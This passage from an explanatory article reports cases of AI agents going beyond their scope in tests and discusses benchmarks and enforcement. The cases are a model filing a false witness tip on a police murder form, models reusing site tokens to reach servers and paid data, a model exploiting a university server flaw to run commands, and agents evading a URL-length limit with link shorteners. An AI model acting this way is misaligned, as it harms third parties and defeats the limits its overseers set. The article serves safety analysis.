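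The best-known case involved the Philadelphia police. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and performing them. One page described an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. The model submitted a message saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* notes that the page didn't describe a suspect.

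The model had instructions not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Anthropic acknowledges, in a passage quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". The model submitted a false witness statement in a murder case through a police form that anyone may use, and the police found no unauthorised access to their systems. Both the website and, on a literal reading, the model's instructions permitted it to submit the form.

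The police system flagged the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable.

In other cases, the agent kept going when it should have stopped. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to work out where a photo was taken. It couldn't click through a local government's property map as a person would, so it found access tokens that the site sends to visitors' browsers and used them to query the map's server directly. In a statistics task, the same model used a token from a state agency's public dashboard to get data that the agency charges for.

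Mythos Preview, an earlier model, went further when a university's online analysis tool returned an error. Search Engine Journal reports that the model found a flaw in the university's software, ran commands on the server and completed its calculations there. The university hadn't permitted this, although the model was still doing the task it had been set.

Some of the form submissions were mistakes. In one test, Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final step, but it submitted forms several times because it expected another confirmation page. An unreleased model submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it.

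Anthropic says the cases it has found in these categories had minimal real-world impact and considers them much less severe than the security incidents it reported in July and September. The US government took a harsher view, with a White House statement, quoted by Ghaffary in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, referring to "unauthorised and fraudulent use" of government and other systems. Officials said they were now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties. Both descriptions cover a wide range of conduct, from using a link shortener to running commands on somebody else's server, and Anthropic withheld many details at the request of the organisations involved.

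### How researchers test whether agents stay in scope

Anthropic found these cases by searching records of its own tests. This can reveal behaviour nobody thought to test for, but only after it has happened. It also depends on somebody recognising the problem, which took more than two months in the case of the police tip.

Benchmarks set an agent's limits before it runs. ST-WebAgentBench checks the record of a web agent's actions against an organisation's policies after each run. τ-bench states the rules in the agent's instructions and enforces only basic checks, so the agent can break most of the rules. Both can therefore show whether an agent follows a stated rule when nothing forces it to.

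Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, who describe these two benchmarks, asked a different question. They enforced the limits and measured how much work the agents could still do. The paper calls its evaluation "policy-graded", which refers to increasing levels of restriction and not to marks for compliance. The researchers used the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, in which agents work with text commands on a computer, at three levels:

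| Level | What the agent could do |
|---|---|
| Control | Run with full administrator powers, connect to any website and write to any folder |
| Non-root | Run as an ordinary user, with the network and files still open |
| Strictest | Run as an ordinary user with further limits on privileges, connect only to approved websites and write only to a few folders |

The operating system enforced the restrictions, and the agents learned of them only when an operation failed. Twelve models, each with a particular coding tool, tried every task three times at each level.

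All twelve completed fewer tasks and cost more to run at the strictest level. The extremes were:

| Model and tool | Change in tasks completed | Change in average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 with Grok Build | −7.1 percentage points | +167.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with Codex | −18.0 points | +16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with Claude Code | −18.3 points | +21.4% |

The other nine fell between these figures on both measures. Seven of the 89 tasks were impossible at the strictest level because they required something the restrictions forbade. Without those seven, the loss ranged from 2.4 points for Grok 4.5 to 13.5 for Claude Sonnet 5. Davidovich and colleagues warn against ranking the models by small differences, since each had only three attempts per task. Their employer, Accomplish AI, paid for the work.

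The agents' behavior after a refusal is more relevant to overreach. On the 82 possible tasks, the share of runs that ended early rose only from 2.4% without restrictions to 2.7% at the strictest level, while the share that ran out of time rose from 12.0% to 16.4%. Agents were especially persistent in trying to use the network. In runs where the software blocked at least one connection, it blocked an average of 10.5, compared with 1.4 operations in runs that hit a limit on privileges.

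The researchers also read 200 restricted runs in which GPT-5.6 Luna attempted one of two tasks. Almost all the added cost came from workarounds, such as rebuilding tools from source code or finding substitute data. When a task has a permitted solution, users often want this persistence. A developer probably won't mind if the agent gets the same tool from an approved site, but might well mind if it uses different data without saying so.

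Davidovich and colleagues don't measure whether an agent would have respected a limit that it could break. They also count a run as a failure when the agent recognises that a task is impossible, stops and explains why. Yet PocketOS needed its agent to do this when the credential didn't match. A benchmark that gives credit only for finished tasks may even favour an agent that looks for another token.

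### Training a model to respect limits, or enforcing them

Crane argues that instructions to a model are "advisory, not enforcing", and that enforcement belongs in the services an agent uses, such as their token systems and the code that handles deletions. The PocketOS incident is good evidence for this, because the agent deleted the database even though it had explicit safety rules and ran on what Crane describes as the industry's most capable model.

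Training could make such behaviour rarer, but a model that respects its limits can still be wrong about the facts. Haiku 4.5 expected another confirmation page, so it may have been trying to stop where it was told to. Being more willing to obey wouldn't have helped it recognise that this button was the final one. Software that blocked the submission would have worked regardless of what the model expected.

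There is also a reason not to let the model doing the task decide what it is authorised to do. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports on Anthropic's September review of incidents in which Claude models reached the open internet. Anthropic named two causes, recklessness and biased reasoning, the latter meaning that the models interpreted evidence selectively in ways that justified their actions. If that diagnosis is right, a model's judgement of its own authority is least reliable when an unauthorised step would help it finish.

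However, enforcement works only against actions that somebody anticipated. The police tip would have passed nearly every check described so far, because it needed no login, spent no money, deleted nothing and went to a public form. A ban on submitting forms would have stopped it, but would also stop an assistant from booking a hotel. A narrower rule against false statements to the police is easy to write, but software can't apply it without judging what the message says, so the protection again depends on a model, either the agent itself or a reviewer.

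Enforced limits can also fail when an agent treats them as obstacles to get around. Some of Anthropic's fetch tools limited the length of web addresses, partly to prevent injection attacks. The software enforced the limit as written, but several models, including Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5, got around it with free link shorteners, which create short addresses that lead to the same pages as long ones. Designers can block link shorteners, but an agent that keeps looking for workarounds will try any that remain.

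The two approaches therefore depend on each other. Auto mode combines them in a small way. Each refusal blocks one action and includes an instruction not to work around the block, and that instruction is meant to affect what the agent tries next. Anthropic hasn't reported how often agents follow it.

The case for enforcement is much stronger when an agent could delete a production database. Such deletions are rare, easy for software to recognise and potentially ruinous, so requiring a delay or a separate approval causes little disruption. Filling in a public form, by contrast, is common and usually harmless. Whether it is acceptable depends on what the agent writes, so a designer has to rely more on the model's judgement and on reviewing what it did.

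Anthropic can retrain its own models, but after the October findings it also took away some of their access. Engadget reports that Anthropic stopped running some public tests, moved others offline or rebuilt them so they no longer reach live websites, and heavily restricted what its models can do with some internet tools. It also built software to detect and block the behaviours it had found. According to Search Engine Journal, all internal evaluations are now cut off from the live web. This protects the websites, but offline tests may miss the kind of behaviour that led to the police tip, because it arose when a model encountered a real page that nobody had prepared for it.
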